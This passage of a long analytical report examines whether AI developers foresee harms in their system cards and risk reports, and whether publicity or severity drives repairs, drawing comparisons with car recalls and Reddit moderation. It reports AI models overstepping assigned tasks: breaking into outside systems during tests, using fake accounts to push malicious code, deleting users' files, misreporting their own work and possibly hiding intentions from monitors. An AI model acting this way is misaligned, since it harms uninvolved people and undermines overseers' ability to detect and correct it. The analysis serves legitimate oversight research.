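The foreseen share can rise even if foresight has not improved. If auditors found a share of 40% for the models of 2024 and 60% for those of 2026, the increase could come from longer cards, a change in how harms become public, or too little time for the newer models' failures to emerge.

### What a fair comparison requires

The grading rule has to stay the same for old and new models. Coders should grade them all in one mixed batch, because their standards may drift if they grade one year's models long after the other's. They also can't rely on the developer's categories. In the July 2026 card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI merged its tests for hate and harassment, renamed "violence" as "gore", and warned readers against comparing its scores with those in earlier cards. It had already introduced a harder set of tests because models were doing so well on the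 old one, so a lower score on the new set doesn't mean that foresight got worse.

The harms compared across periods also have to come from the same kind of record. In July 2026 Anthropic searched its test logs and found three cases in which Claude models had broken into outside organisations' real systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* explains that the company began the search after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Without that search, the three cases might never have entered any database. If developers search their logs in one period but not in another, the mix of recorded harms will change even if the models behave the same.

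The comparison also has to cover an equal period after each model's release. By December 2026, people had been using GPT-5.6 for five months, while GPT-4o had come out two and a half years earlier. An auditor could address this by counting only harms that occurred and were recorded within six months of a model's release. That would miss harms that develop slowly, such as emotional dependence, but a much longer period is impractical because versions change quickly. For example, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant in May and June 2026 and replaced it in August.

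An auditor also needs about 95 harms from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 40% to 60% in the share foreseen, at the usual 5% significance level.

Even then, longer cards can raise the share when developers have learned nothing. Suppose, as an invented example, that each line in a card has a 5% chance of matching any given harm by luck. A card with *n* lines then covers a share of 1 − 0.95ⁿ:

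| Lines in the card | Real harms covered | Invented harms covered | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 40% | 0 points |
| 40 | 87% | 87% | 0 points |

The foreseen share more than doubles, but the longer card is just as likely to match a harm that never happened.

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of model cards for frontier models that meets these conditions. The snapshots of Hugging Face model cards from 2022 and 2024 come closest to showing a trend, but small developers and hobbyists wrote most of those cards.

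### When tests entered system cards

A rougher approach is to check whether developers began testing for a harm before or after it became news. The table lists the earliest clear example of each test in a card from OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. An older card may contain some version of a test, which could change the order in a few rows.

| What the test covers | Developer and date | First widely reported harm | Test came |
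|---|---|---|---|
| Help with hacking | OpenAI, March 2023 | Extortion of at least 17 organisations using Claude, August 2025 | Before |
| Agents escaping human control | OpenAI, March 2023 | Break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, July 2026 | Before |
| Sycophancy | OpenAI and xAI, August 2025 | GPT-4o update, April 2025 | After |
| Emotional reliance | OpenAI, October 2025 | Suicide of a Belgian man after weeks of talking to a chatbot, March 2023 | After |
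| Mental health emergencies such as delusions | OpenAI, October 2025 | Reports of chatbots feeding users' delusions, spring 2025 | After |
| Destruction of data | Anthropic, April 2026; OpenAI, by July 2026 | Deletion of a customer's database by Replit's coding agent, July 2025 | After |
| Teenage users | OpenAI, August 2026 | Lawsuit over the suicide of a 14-year-old who used Character.AI, October 2024 | After |

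The Anthropic entry refers to the company's system card for Claude Mythos Preview. AISTR's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* reports that the final version of the model attempted something destructive in 0.3% of the cases Anthropic examined.

The two tests that came first concern potentially very large dangers. The other five concern harm to individual users, which OpenAI's formal process mostly left out. So developers seem to have looked furthest ahead where they most feared catastrophe.

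But the early tests were only loosely related to the later harms. In 2023, outside researchers found that GPT-4 was poor at copying itself and acquiring resources. The models that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 were far more capable, and did so while taking a test. A strict coder might grade that harm as no more than "named in general" from the 2023 work.

Developers also appear to be reacting faster. About two and a half years passed between the Belgian case and OpenAI's tests for emotional reliance, compared with four months between the GPT-4o update and the first sycophancy tests. Part of this apparent speedup arises because the table includes a harm first reported in 2025 only if a developer had begun testing for it by 2026, so long delays for recent harms can't appear yet.

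The table also leaves out tests for harms that have not happened, so two out of seven is not an estimate of how often developers are early.

### Learning, or listing last year's failures

The hopeful reading of the table is that developers are learning. The less hopeful one is that each card lists the previous year's failures.

OpenAI deliberately builds many of its tests from past failures. One set in the August 2026 card consists of conversations in which users had reported a factual error to OpenAI. Across that set and two others, the new version of GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant. This helps users, who are probably more likely to suffer from an old problem than a new one. But tests built from old failures are a poor way to discover kinds of failure that no earlier model has shown.

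A test added after a harm counts as foresight only for models released later. OpenAI's sycophancy test of August 2025 can't improve the grade for the GPT-4o update, because nobody had the result when the company decided to release the update. The test does count for GPT-5, whose system card included it. By the same rule, xAI gets credit for testing Grok 4 after another company's failure, although it then released Grok 4.1 with a worse score.

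This rule creates a problem for anyone measuring a trend. As the list of known harms grows, more of each new model's harms will be repeats, and repeats are easier to foresee. An invented example:

| | Earlier models | Later models |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated harms foreseen | 6 of 10 (60%) | 12 of 15 (80%) |
| New harms foreseen | 2 of 10 (20%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| All harms foreseen | 8 of 20 (40%) | 13 of 20 (65%) |

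The total rises by 25 percentage points even though developers get no better at foreseeing new harms. An auditor should therefore report new and repeat harms separately. A harm is a repeat if the same behaviour, by any company's model, had been widely reported before the release date. Sol's file deletions in July 2026 would count as repeats, since Replit's agent had destroyed a database a year earlier.

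The public evidence is mostly about harms that have been seen before, and foresight of those does seem to be improving, at least in part. There is very little evidence on whether developers are getting better at foreseeing new harms. OpenAI's simulation did find calculator hacking, but only when the company ran it retrospectively.

### Anthropic's argument about unknown risks

System cards deal mainly with risks already identified, but Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes an argument about undiscovered problems. The report covers the company's models as of 15 July, chiefly Claude Mythos 5 and a somewhat stronger internal model called Model 2.

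Anthropic claims that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely" in these models. Roughly, a model is misaligned if something in its processing could affect what it does and a well-informed, reasonable person would consider that thing unethical, illegal or contrary to the principles Anthropic gave the model. Misalignment is pervasive if it appears across a wide range of situations, and severe if it could contribute to one of eight routes to catastrophe that Anthropic has listed, such as a model copying itself to outside computers or planting flaws in code to help future models.

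Part of the case rests on experience with earlier models:

1. Anthropic trained its earlier models in much the same way as the new ones.
2. If those models had been severely and pervasively misaligned, staff would probably have noticed, because the models are poor at hiding what they are doing.
3. Staff noticed nothing of the kind.
4. The new models are therefore unlikely to have the problem.

Anthropic has other reasons too. When its researchers deliberately trained models to be misaligned, the results were obvious. The company also thinks ordinary training would be unlikely to produce such a problem without some sign along the way, and that its tests of the new models would probably have revealed it.

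A separate claim is that the threat modelling is "sufficient", meaning the eight routes cover enough of the danger to make an assessment based on them reliable. Anthropic believes that each route is either unlikely or one it would detect or block in time.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) had already appealed to earlier models in arguing that the risk of sabotage was small.

This argument has some merit, because models with similar training often behave similarly. But a clean record is weak evidence by itself. If each new model had an independent chance of severe misalignment, 20 clean models in a row would rule out only a chance above about 14% per model, at 95% confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/20)). The argument depends much more on whether the models really are similar and whether Anthropic would have noticed a problem.

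Anthropic acknowledges both weaknesses, listing among other limitations that models may be better at hiding than it believes and that their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they grow.

The AI commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts that unknown pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, provided Model 2 resembles other Claude models, but rejects the claim about threat modelling. Anthropic thought about the eight routes and prepared for them, thezvi argues, so its success with them is weak evidence about how it would handle a danger it did not think of. The eight would be representative only if they worked like a held-out test set, which is a set of questions that researchers keep out of a model's training to test how it performs on unfamiliar ones. This seems right to me as a point about evidence.

 

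The same commentator gives a reason to expect sudden changes. A model that understands the consequences of getting caught may not try a strategy until it is likely to work. It could then have a dangerous ability for some time and show no sign of using it, so good behaviour by weaker models would be poor evidence about stronger ones.

Outside reviewers have not settled whether foresight is improving. For METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of the report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. They had no access to logs or staff, so they could not check for themselves whether Anthropic would have noticed a problem.

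### When a model gets new tools

Inferences from earlier models are least reliable when a new model can do things they could not. Mythos 5 is a partial test of this. The UK AI Security Institute asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, gave it real internet access and ran it without its usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes how the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

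Anthropic had not yet reviewed those transcripts when it published the August report. The transcripts show how much damage a model can cause online through the familiar fault of going too far in pursuit of an assigned task. They don't refute the report's main claim, since a model with this fault may have no harmful aims elsewhere.

The fault does seem to have been known already. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed this incident and the company's own three to poor operational security and two problems with the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company said it had described both problems in earlier system cards. In one case, according to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, Mythos 5 recognised that publishing a software package would be an attack if its surroundings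 were real, then persuaded itself that they were simulated.

If Anthropic describes its earlier cards accurately, experience with older models predicted how Mythos 5 would reason, but not what would happen when the network was real. An auditor would still need to check how specific those cards were.

The incidents cast more doubt on the assumption that Anthropic would notice a problem. Casar's office points out that one break-in in April 2026 went undetected for about three months. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) then disclosed a fourth incident, from January. Staff found it in August, after the first search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed it.

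Anthropic responded by scanning roughly 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others as serious. That is good evidence about break-ins that leave visible traces, such as web addresses, but much weaker evidence about a model that conceals its intentions.

The company's safeguards also failed unexpectedly. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that staff found no clearly concerning misuse in the conversations they checked, but Anthropic still concluded that there was "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". It is sensible to treat one unforeseen failure as a sign that there may be others, and the same reasoning applies to the break-ins.

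Anthropic became more cautious. In June, it corrected the summary of its Mythos 5 card, which had mistakenly described alignment risk as "low" instead of "very low". In August, it raised its rating of misalignment risk to "low", citing the recent cybersecurity incidents. Harm that had already occurred prompted the higher rating, so the change is evidence of learning but not of foresight.

Measuring new abilities is also getting harder. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying it is less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier ones, because its most concrete tests no longer register improvements. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on extensive private data, agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR found it plausible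 that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, the point at which automated research doubles the pace of AI progress.

### The trend for chat products and for agents

The evidence suggests that foresight has improved modestly for chat products. OpenAI now tests for sycophancy, emotional reliance, delusions and harm to teenagers, none of which had its own test in the GPT-4 card. It also simulates long conversations and forecasts how often some problems will occur. A developer about to repeat the GPT-4o mistake today would probably be able to see the problem in its test results before release. But all of those tests were added after public harm, so developers have improved at foreseeing harms that have already happened once. It is unknown whether they have become better at anticipating new ones.

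For agents, there is not yet enough evidence to say whether foresight is getting better or worse. Some individual warnings have been better than anything in the early chat cards. OpenAI, for example, tested Sol for destructive actions and reported the decline before customers lost their files. But the record covers little more than a year of widespread use, and the agents' abilities and tools changed throughout it. The harms of 2026 included break-ins that developers discovered months late, so the list for that year is probably incomplete.

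## Testing whether publicity or severity decides what gets fixed

Developers usually know of more faults than they can repair at once, so they must choose which to repair first. Many people suspect that when two faults cause equally severe harm, developers repair the one with more news coverage sooner.

Publicity and severity could both affect what gets fixed. A developer might always repair fatal faults before minor ones but, among the fatal faults, start with those that journalists have written about. Because severe harms also tend to get more coverage, a study has to estimate both effects together.

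### How to test the claim

The outcome to measure is the number of days from the first public report of a harm to the first repair, meaning any change to the model, its instructions or the product that makes the harm less likely. The auditor should also record when the repair is complete, since a developer in a hurry may make a partial change first. For example, in January 2026 X limited Grok's image editing to paying users, who could still use it to undress people in photographs.

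The best measure of coverage is a running count of the articles that had appeared by each day. A final total would mislead, because harms that take longer to repair have more time to be written about, which would make coverage seem to slow repairs down. The count must also exclude articles published after the repair, since some of them report the repair itself. In *Reddit and the Fourth Estate*, a study of how Reddit sanctions its communities, Habib and Nithyanand (2021) counted articles only up to the month before each sanction.

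Coders would grade severity by the damage per case, the number of people affected and whether the damage is reversible, using descriptions that leave out how much publicity the case received. Misuse needs a separate analysis because publicity can make it more dangerous. Once a jailbreak is on social media, thousands of people can copy it, so a developer that rushes to fix it may be responding to severity.

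The study also has to control for how hard each repair is and how many people use the product. Restoring an old version of a model takes about a day, while retraining can take months. Popular products have more victims, attract more journalists and probably have more staff to repair them.

Some faults will still be unfixed when the study ends, and leaving them out can reverse the result. Suppose a developer fixes five famous faults after 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 days. Of five obscure faults, it fixes one after 10 days and another after 20, and the other three are still unfixed after 300 days. If the auditor averages only the fixed faults, the developer appears to fix obscure faults faster (15 days against 30), although it has not fixed most of them.

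Survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial, deals with this problem. It estimates the chance that a developer repairs a harm on day *t*, given that it has not done so already:

daily chance of repair = baseline(*t*) × exp(*a* × coverage + *b* × severity + *c* × difficulty + *d* × users)

The baseline is the daily chance of repair for a harm that scores zero on all four measures. If the auditor measures coverage in doublings of the number of articles and *a* is 0.2, each doubling raises the daily chance of repair by about 22% (e^0.2 ≈ 1.22). If the publicity claim is right, *a* is above zero. If severity matters too, *b* is also above zero.

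If half of the harms in a study had heavy coverage and half had little, the study would need about 66 repaired harms for an 80% chance of detecting that heavy coverage doubles the daily chance of repair. It would need about 190 to detect a 50% increase. Nobody seems to have published such a study of AI developers.

### Why incident databases are not enough

Public incident databases get most of their cases from the news, so they contain few of the unpublicized harms that the study needs for comparison.

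The databases leave out faults that nobody wrote about, which could bias the result in either direction. If developers ignore those faults, the slowest responses are missing, and coverage looks less important than it is. Coverage looks more important than it is if developers fix most faults before a journalist hears of them, because the missing responses are then the fastest.

If nearly all the severe cases are famous and nearly all the mild ones obscure, no statistical method can separate the effect of severity from that of coverage. The auditor therefore needs severe harms that got little coverage and mild ones that got a lot.

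Databases also record repairs poorly. The AI Incident Database's entry on Matt Shumer's deleted files gives the date of the loss, links to four reports and mentions that OpenAI was adding safeguards, but doesn't give a date for the repair. An auditor would also have to search release notes and company statements. The best source would be the developer's own list of known faults, with the dates when staff found and fixed each one.

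### Response times in four cases

Times in the table run from when the harm began or first became widely known. The ratings for coverage, severity and difficulty are rough judgements, because nobody has measured these in the same way for all four cases.

| Case and start of the clock | First repair | Later repair | Coverage | Severity | Difficulty of repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery, 24 April 2025 | 3 days: new system prompt | 5 days: previous version restored | High | Medium: many users, mostly mild harm | Low |
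| Grok's sexualised images, 31 December 2025 | 8 days: editing limited to paying users | 14 days: partial block on editing real people | Very high | High | Low |
| GPT-5.6 Sol's file deletions, 10 July 2026 | Unknown: OpenAI promised changes on day 6 | 3 to 6 weeks: check on every deletion command | Medium to high | Medium: few known victims, some permanent losses | Medium |
| ChatGPT's distressed and teenage users, 26 August 2025 | 34 days: parental controls | About a year: first separate tests for users under 18 | High | Very high | High |

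The last row measures time from the Raine family's lawsuit. On 29 September 2025, OpenAI introduced parental controls that let parents link their account to a teenager's and restrict the teenager's use.

The most severe harm took longer to address than the flattery or the images, perhaps because it was harder to fix. To undo the flattery, OpenAI only had to restore an earlier version of GPT-4o. Protecting a suicidal teenager requires recognising from a conversation that the user is a teenager and in crisis, and then deciding whom to tell.

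All four cases had a lot of coverage, so they cannot show what happens without it. With only four cases, a match between a factor and the response times could also be luck. Four cases can be ordered in 24 ways, so a factor with no influence would have a 1 in 24 chance of matching the order of the response times perfectly. With three factors to choose from, the chance that at least one matches by luck is about 12%, if the factors are independent.

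The starting date matters even more. Users complained on OpenAI's forum in March 2026 that Codex had deleted their files, about five months before the August repair. A post on X about Grok undressing people had more than 27 million views in June 2025, seven months before the first restriction in the table.

These earlier complaints give mixed evidence. The forum posts got little attention and led to no known repair. Shumer's post had 4.5 million views, according to a report in the database, and a repair followed within six weeks. This fits the claim that publicity decides what gets fixed, although Sol's error with the HOME setting may have been a new fault. But the post about Grok had about six times as many views as Shumer's, and xAI still let the practice grow.

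### Safeguards adopted before any harm

Developers sometimes act without an embarrassing incident. On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections against helping people make biological and other weapons of mass destruction, including programs that scan conversations for dangerous content and tighter security against theft of the model. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model was dangerous enough to need these protections, but it had not established that it was. Nobody had publicly linked a biological attack to Claude.

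OpenAI's decision in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is a second example. The company had planned to launch the model in October, and *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that people expected it to power both ChatGPT and Codex. The model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one on staying within the authorised scope of a task and the other on reporting what it had done. No customers had been harmed, because none had used the model.

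Both cases show that developers sometimes act before any bad press. They do not refute the narrower claim that developers repair harms only after bad press, since there was no harm to repair. Anthropic's decision fits the view that severity matters, because an engineered pandemic would be among the worst harms a model could contribute to.

The Astra case is less clear. Other models that exceeded their instructions had deleted customers' files and broken into Hugging Face that summer, so the fault had already been in the news for two months. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI with taking its duty to limit harm seriously but objects that a private company should not make that decision. If the decision is voluntary, the company's incentives matter, including its reputation.

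Precaution can also bring good publicity. OpenAI told Axios first when it slowed work on an earlier Astra model in August because of the model's cyber abilities. The precaution may still have been sincere, but an auditor should not assume that publicity played no part in a decision just because it was made before any harm occurred.

OpenAI's two-week pause in training after the Hugging Face break-in is even harder to classify, because the break-in was both severe and widely publicized, and either could explain the pause. *Path to Astra* reports that OpenAI used the time to isolate its training systems better, expand monitoring and strengthen its alignment training. OpenAI held back some larger training runs for longer and restarted one of them on 28 August.

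### Evidence from car recalls

Car safety has better data, because American carmakers have to report recalls to a regulator. The most relevant study, *The Effects of the News Media on a Firm's Voluntary Product Recalls* (Astvansh, Wang and Shi, 2022), covered 22 car brands from June 2009 to December 2020, with 2,921 monthly observations and 2,501 recalls. A recall counted as voluntary if the regulator had not opened an investigation first.

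The researchers compared the number of news reports about the safety of a brand's cars in one month with the number of cars the brand recalled the next month, relative to its sales. When the number of reports rose from one to nine, voluntary recalls rose by 75% of their average. The number of reports had no significant effect on involuntary recalls, over which managers have less control.

A dangerous defect causes both news coverage and recalls, so simply comparing the two could mislead. The researchers used an instrumental variable, something that affects coverage but should not affect recalls in any other way. They chose news about environmental, social and governance problems at similar carmakers, which tends to increase coverage of the brand being studied.

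This assumption may fail. Carmakers share suppliers, and many brands had to recall cars because of Takata's faulty airbags. News about one brand's airbags could therefore predict another's recalls even if the coverage didn't influence any manager. As a check, the researchers used a second statistical method that needs no such instrument. The effect was still significant, but its coefficient fell from 0.229 to 0.044, which would reduce the estimated increase from 75% of the average to about 14%. Coverage probably has some effect, but its size is very uncertain.

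Severity seems to matter as well. The effect appeared for defects that could cause a death, fire or crash, but not for minor ones such as a misprint in the owner's manual. This suggests that news speeds up the repair of dangerous faults more than it diverts effort to trivial ones. However, only 176 of the 2,122 voluntary recalls were minor, so an effect on them would have been hard to detect.

Astvansh and Wang (2024), in *The dynamic interdependencies among the negativity and the positivity in news*, also studied recalls, covering the same number of carmakers over a shorter period and using 19,812 articles and 164,944 tweets. Carmakers recalled fewer vehicles after a month of more negative news, but more after more negative tweets. In the 2022 study, negative news had strengthened the effect of coverage on recalls. The conflict may come from how the studies measured tone, since one used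 a trained language model and the other counted types of words, but it is still a reason not to rely on either result alone.

Managers may also delay a recall because they fear the coverage it would bring. *Before It's Too Late* models a profit-maximising carmaker and finds that it will consider delaying a recall when media exposure would do more damage to sales. Data from the car industry support the model. Fear of coverage should be a weaker reason for delay at AI companies, which can often change an AI model on their own servers without telling anyone. But any study that relied on public announcements would miss these silent repairs.

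None of this shows that carmakers fix the worst defects first. Satish Jayachandran and colleagues found that companies took longer to issue a recall when the defect was more severe, according to a summary by the Darla Moore School of Business (2017). Severe defects may be harder to investigate or more expensive to repair, so a study of AI developers needs to measure how difficult each problem is to investigate and fix.

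### Evidence from Reddit and facial analysis

Moderating a website is closer to what AI developers do, because the company can act at once and mostly follows its own rules. Habib and Nithyanand examined 120 Reddit communities that the company banned or quarantined for hateful or abusive content between January 2015 and April 2020. They used software to estimate what share of each community's posts and comments was toxic, then matched each community with an equally toxic one that Reddit had left alone.

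| | Sanctioned communities | Equally toxic communities left alone |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 120 | 120 |
| Average share of toxic content | 24% | 24% |
| Critical mentions in the press | 463 | 31 |
| Average media pressure | 5.6% | 1.9% |

Media pressure is the number of critical mentions divided by (all mentions + 10). Adding ten keeps a community whose only mention is one critical article from scoring 100%.

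Only 43 of the 120 communities had any press coverage before Reddit acted, so something else must have prompted it to act in the other 77 cases. Habib and Nithyanand therefore go too far when they conclude that Reddit sanctions toxic content because of media pressure, even though the gap in coverage is large.

Size could also explain part of the gap. Of the 463 critical mentions, 407 are of just 29 sanctioned communities, all among the most active on the site. Large communities attract both journalists and moderators. The researchers matched communities by popularity in a second comparison, but they did not match on toxicity and popularity at once. The share of toxic posts is also a crude measure of severity, because a thousand insults raise it more than one credible threat does.

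The study also found that media attention increased the problematic behaviour, in the community concerned and elsewhere on Reddit. If coverage of an AI fault has the same effect, a developer would have good reason to deal with publicised faults first.

Facial analysis is an example from AI itself. Public audits showed that several companies' software misjudged the gender of darker-skinned women far more often than that of lighter-skinned men, and Microsoft and Amazon then released new versions. *Saving Face* (2020) measured the remaining gap between the best-served and worst-served groups at 0.25 percentage points for Microsoft and 0.50 for Amazon. The gap for another company, Clarifai, was 19.1 points.

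The companies that had done well on gender still had large gaps on other tasks. *Saving Face* suggests that public audits may lead companies to fix only what the auditors tested. The evidence covers few companies and cannot rule out that the other tasks were harder, but auditors of language models should look for this pattern.

### Information and pressure

Publicity can speed up a repair by alerting a developer to a fault that its staff had missed, or by increasing the pressure to fix a known one. Better monitoring and private reporting could replace publicity if it works mainly by alerting developers, but private reports of obscure harms may achieve little if it works mainly through pressure.

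The key evidence is when the developer first learned of the problem. After the GPT-4o update, complaints probably led to a fix by alerting OpenAI to the problem, since it changed the system prompt as soon as it recognised it. With Grok's images, former employees say that X's safety teams had warned management repeatedly. If they are right, the company learned little from the coverage in January, and the restrictions look like a response to pressure.

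The Hugging Face break-in lies somewhere in between. Domino and Weedon (2026) point out in *Who Is AI Risk For?* that OpenAI acknowledged an internal team had noticed an agent from the experiment reaching the internet in May. OpenAI paused training only after the break-in. But an agent going online is much less alarming than one attacking another company, and the people who noticed it may not have told those who could stop the work.

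The breadth of a repair is another clue to what prompted it. If a company fixes only the case in the headlines and doesn't look for the same fault elsewhere, it may be trying to end a scandal rather than acting on something it has learned. In 2011 Reddit banned a community that shared provocative pictures of minors, after CNN criticised it on air, but took no action against similar communities. The narrow improvements in facial analysis are also consistent with companies responding to publicity.

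Coverage also changes decisions unrelated to finding defects. The Strategic Management Society describes a study that drew on 3,747 observations of car recalls and lobbying from 2008 to 2022 and 15 interviews with lobbyists and company officials. Carmakers whose recalls received negative coverage were less likely to lobby on recall rules, apparently to avoid more attention. A company learns nothing about how to lobby from an article about a faulty brake, so the coverage seems to have influenced carmakers through pressure rather than information.

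An experiment could separate the two roles more cleanly. Researchers would privately report 200 minor faults to a developer on the same day. They would announce that they will publish a random half after 30 days and the rest after six months. The developer would know about every fault from the start, so if it repaired the first half sooner, the difference would come from the pressure of publication. The faults would have to be minor, because leaving a dangerous one in place for an experiment would be wrong.

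Private information is sometimes enough to prompt a fix. The UK AI Security Institute reported its jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 to OpenAI, which worked to fix them before release without any public outcry. OpenAI also discovered calculator hacking largely by itself, and later saw none in its simulation of Sol. The jailbreaks involved a danger that OpenAI's formal rules cover, and calculator hacking was a fault that its own researchers were studying. It is less clear what happens when a private report concerns neither kind of problem.

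### Harms that get little coverage

If publicity matters, people whose problems seldom make the news will wait longest for fixes. Speakers of less-used languages are a likely example. In 2023 researchers at Brown University translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 79% of the requests in at least one of these languages, but to less than 1% in English. Current models may do much better, but developers have far less training data and fewer testers in these languages, which would explain the weakness.

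Beyond jailbreaks, a person in crisis who writes in Zulu may get worse help than one who writes in English, and journalists in New York or London are unlikely to hear about it. An auditor could test this by sending the same long conversations about self-harm in 20 languages, then publish the share of acceptable answers in each. Repeating the test with every new model would show whether developers close any gap between languages as quickly as they fix equally severe faults in English.

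Coverage can also focus on dangers that have not happened yet. Domino and Weedon argue that warnings of runaway systems and human extinction have drawn attention away from what AI is doing to people now. In their view, treating risk as a technical property of a model favours technical remedies over questions of rights and accountability, and this influences which harms companies address and which they put off. Their example is Anthropic, which suspended access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 after the US government raised concerns about a possible jailbreak. Anthropic disputed the concerns but afterwards published a framework for grading the severity of jailbreaks and a programme for reporting them.

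One good reply is that some harms may be impossible to repair, so dangers with no recorded cases need some attention before anyone is harmed. Another is that worrying about the future need not reduce worry about the present. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested this second point in experiments with more than 10,000 people, published in 2025. Participants who read about existential risk became more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation.

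That is fairly strong evidence that the public can worry about two things at once, but a company has a limited number of engineers to work on them. OpenAI's system cards give some support to Domino and Weedon, because the cards cover catastrophic dangers at much greater length than ordinary errors, and most of the tests for harm to individual users came after the harm. But in August 2026, soon after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI fixed the file-deletion problem and published its first separate tests for teenagers. A better test would be whether developers take longer to fix ordinary faults in months when catastrophic dangers dominate the news.
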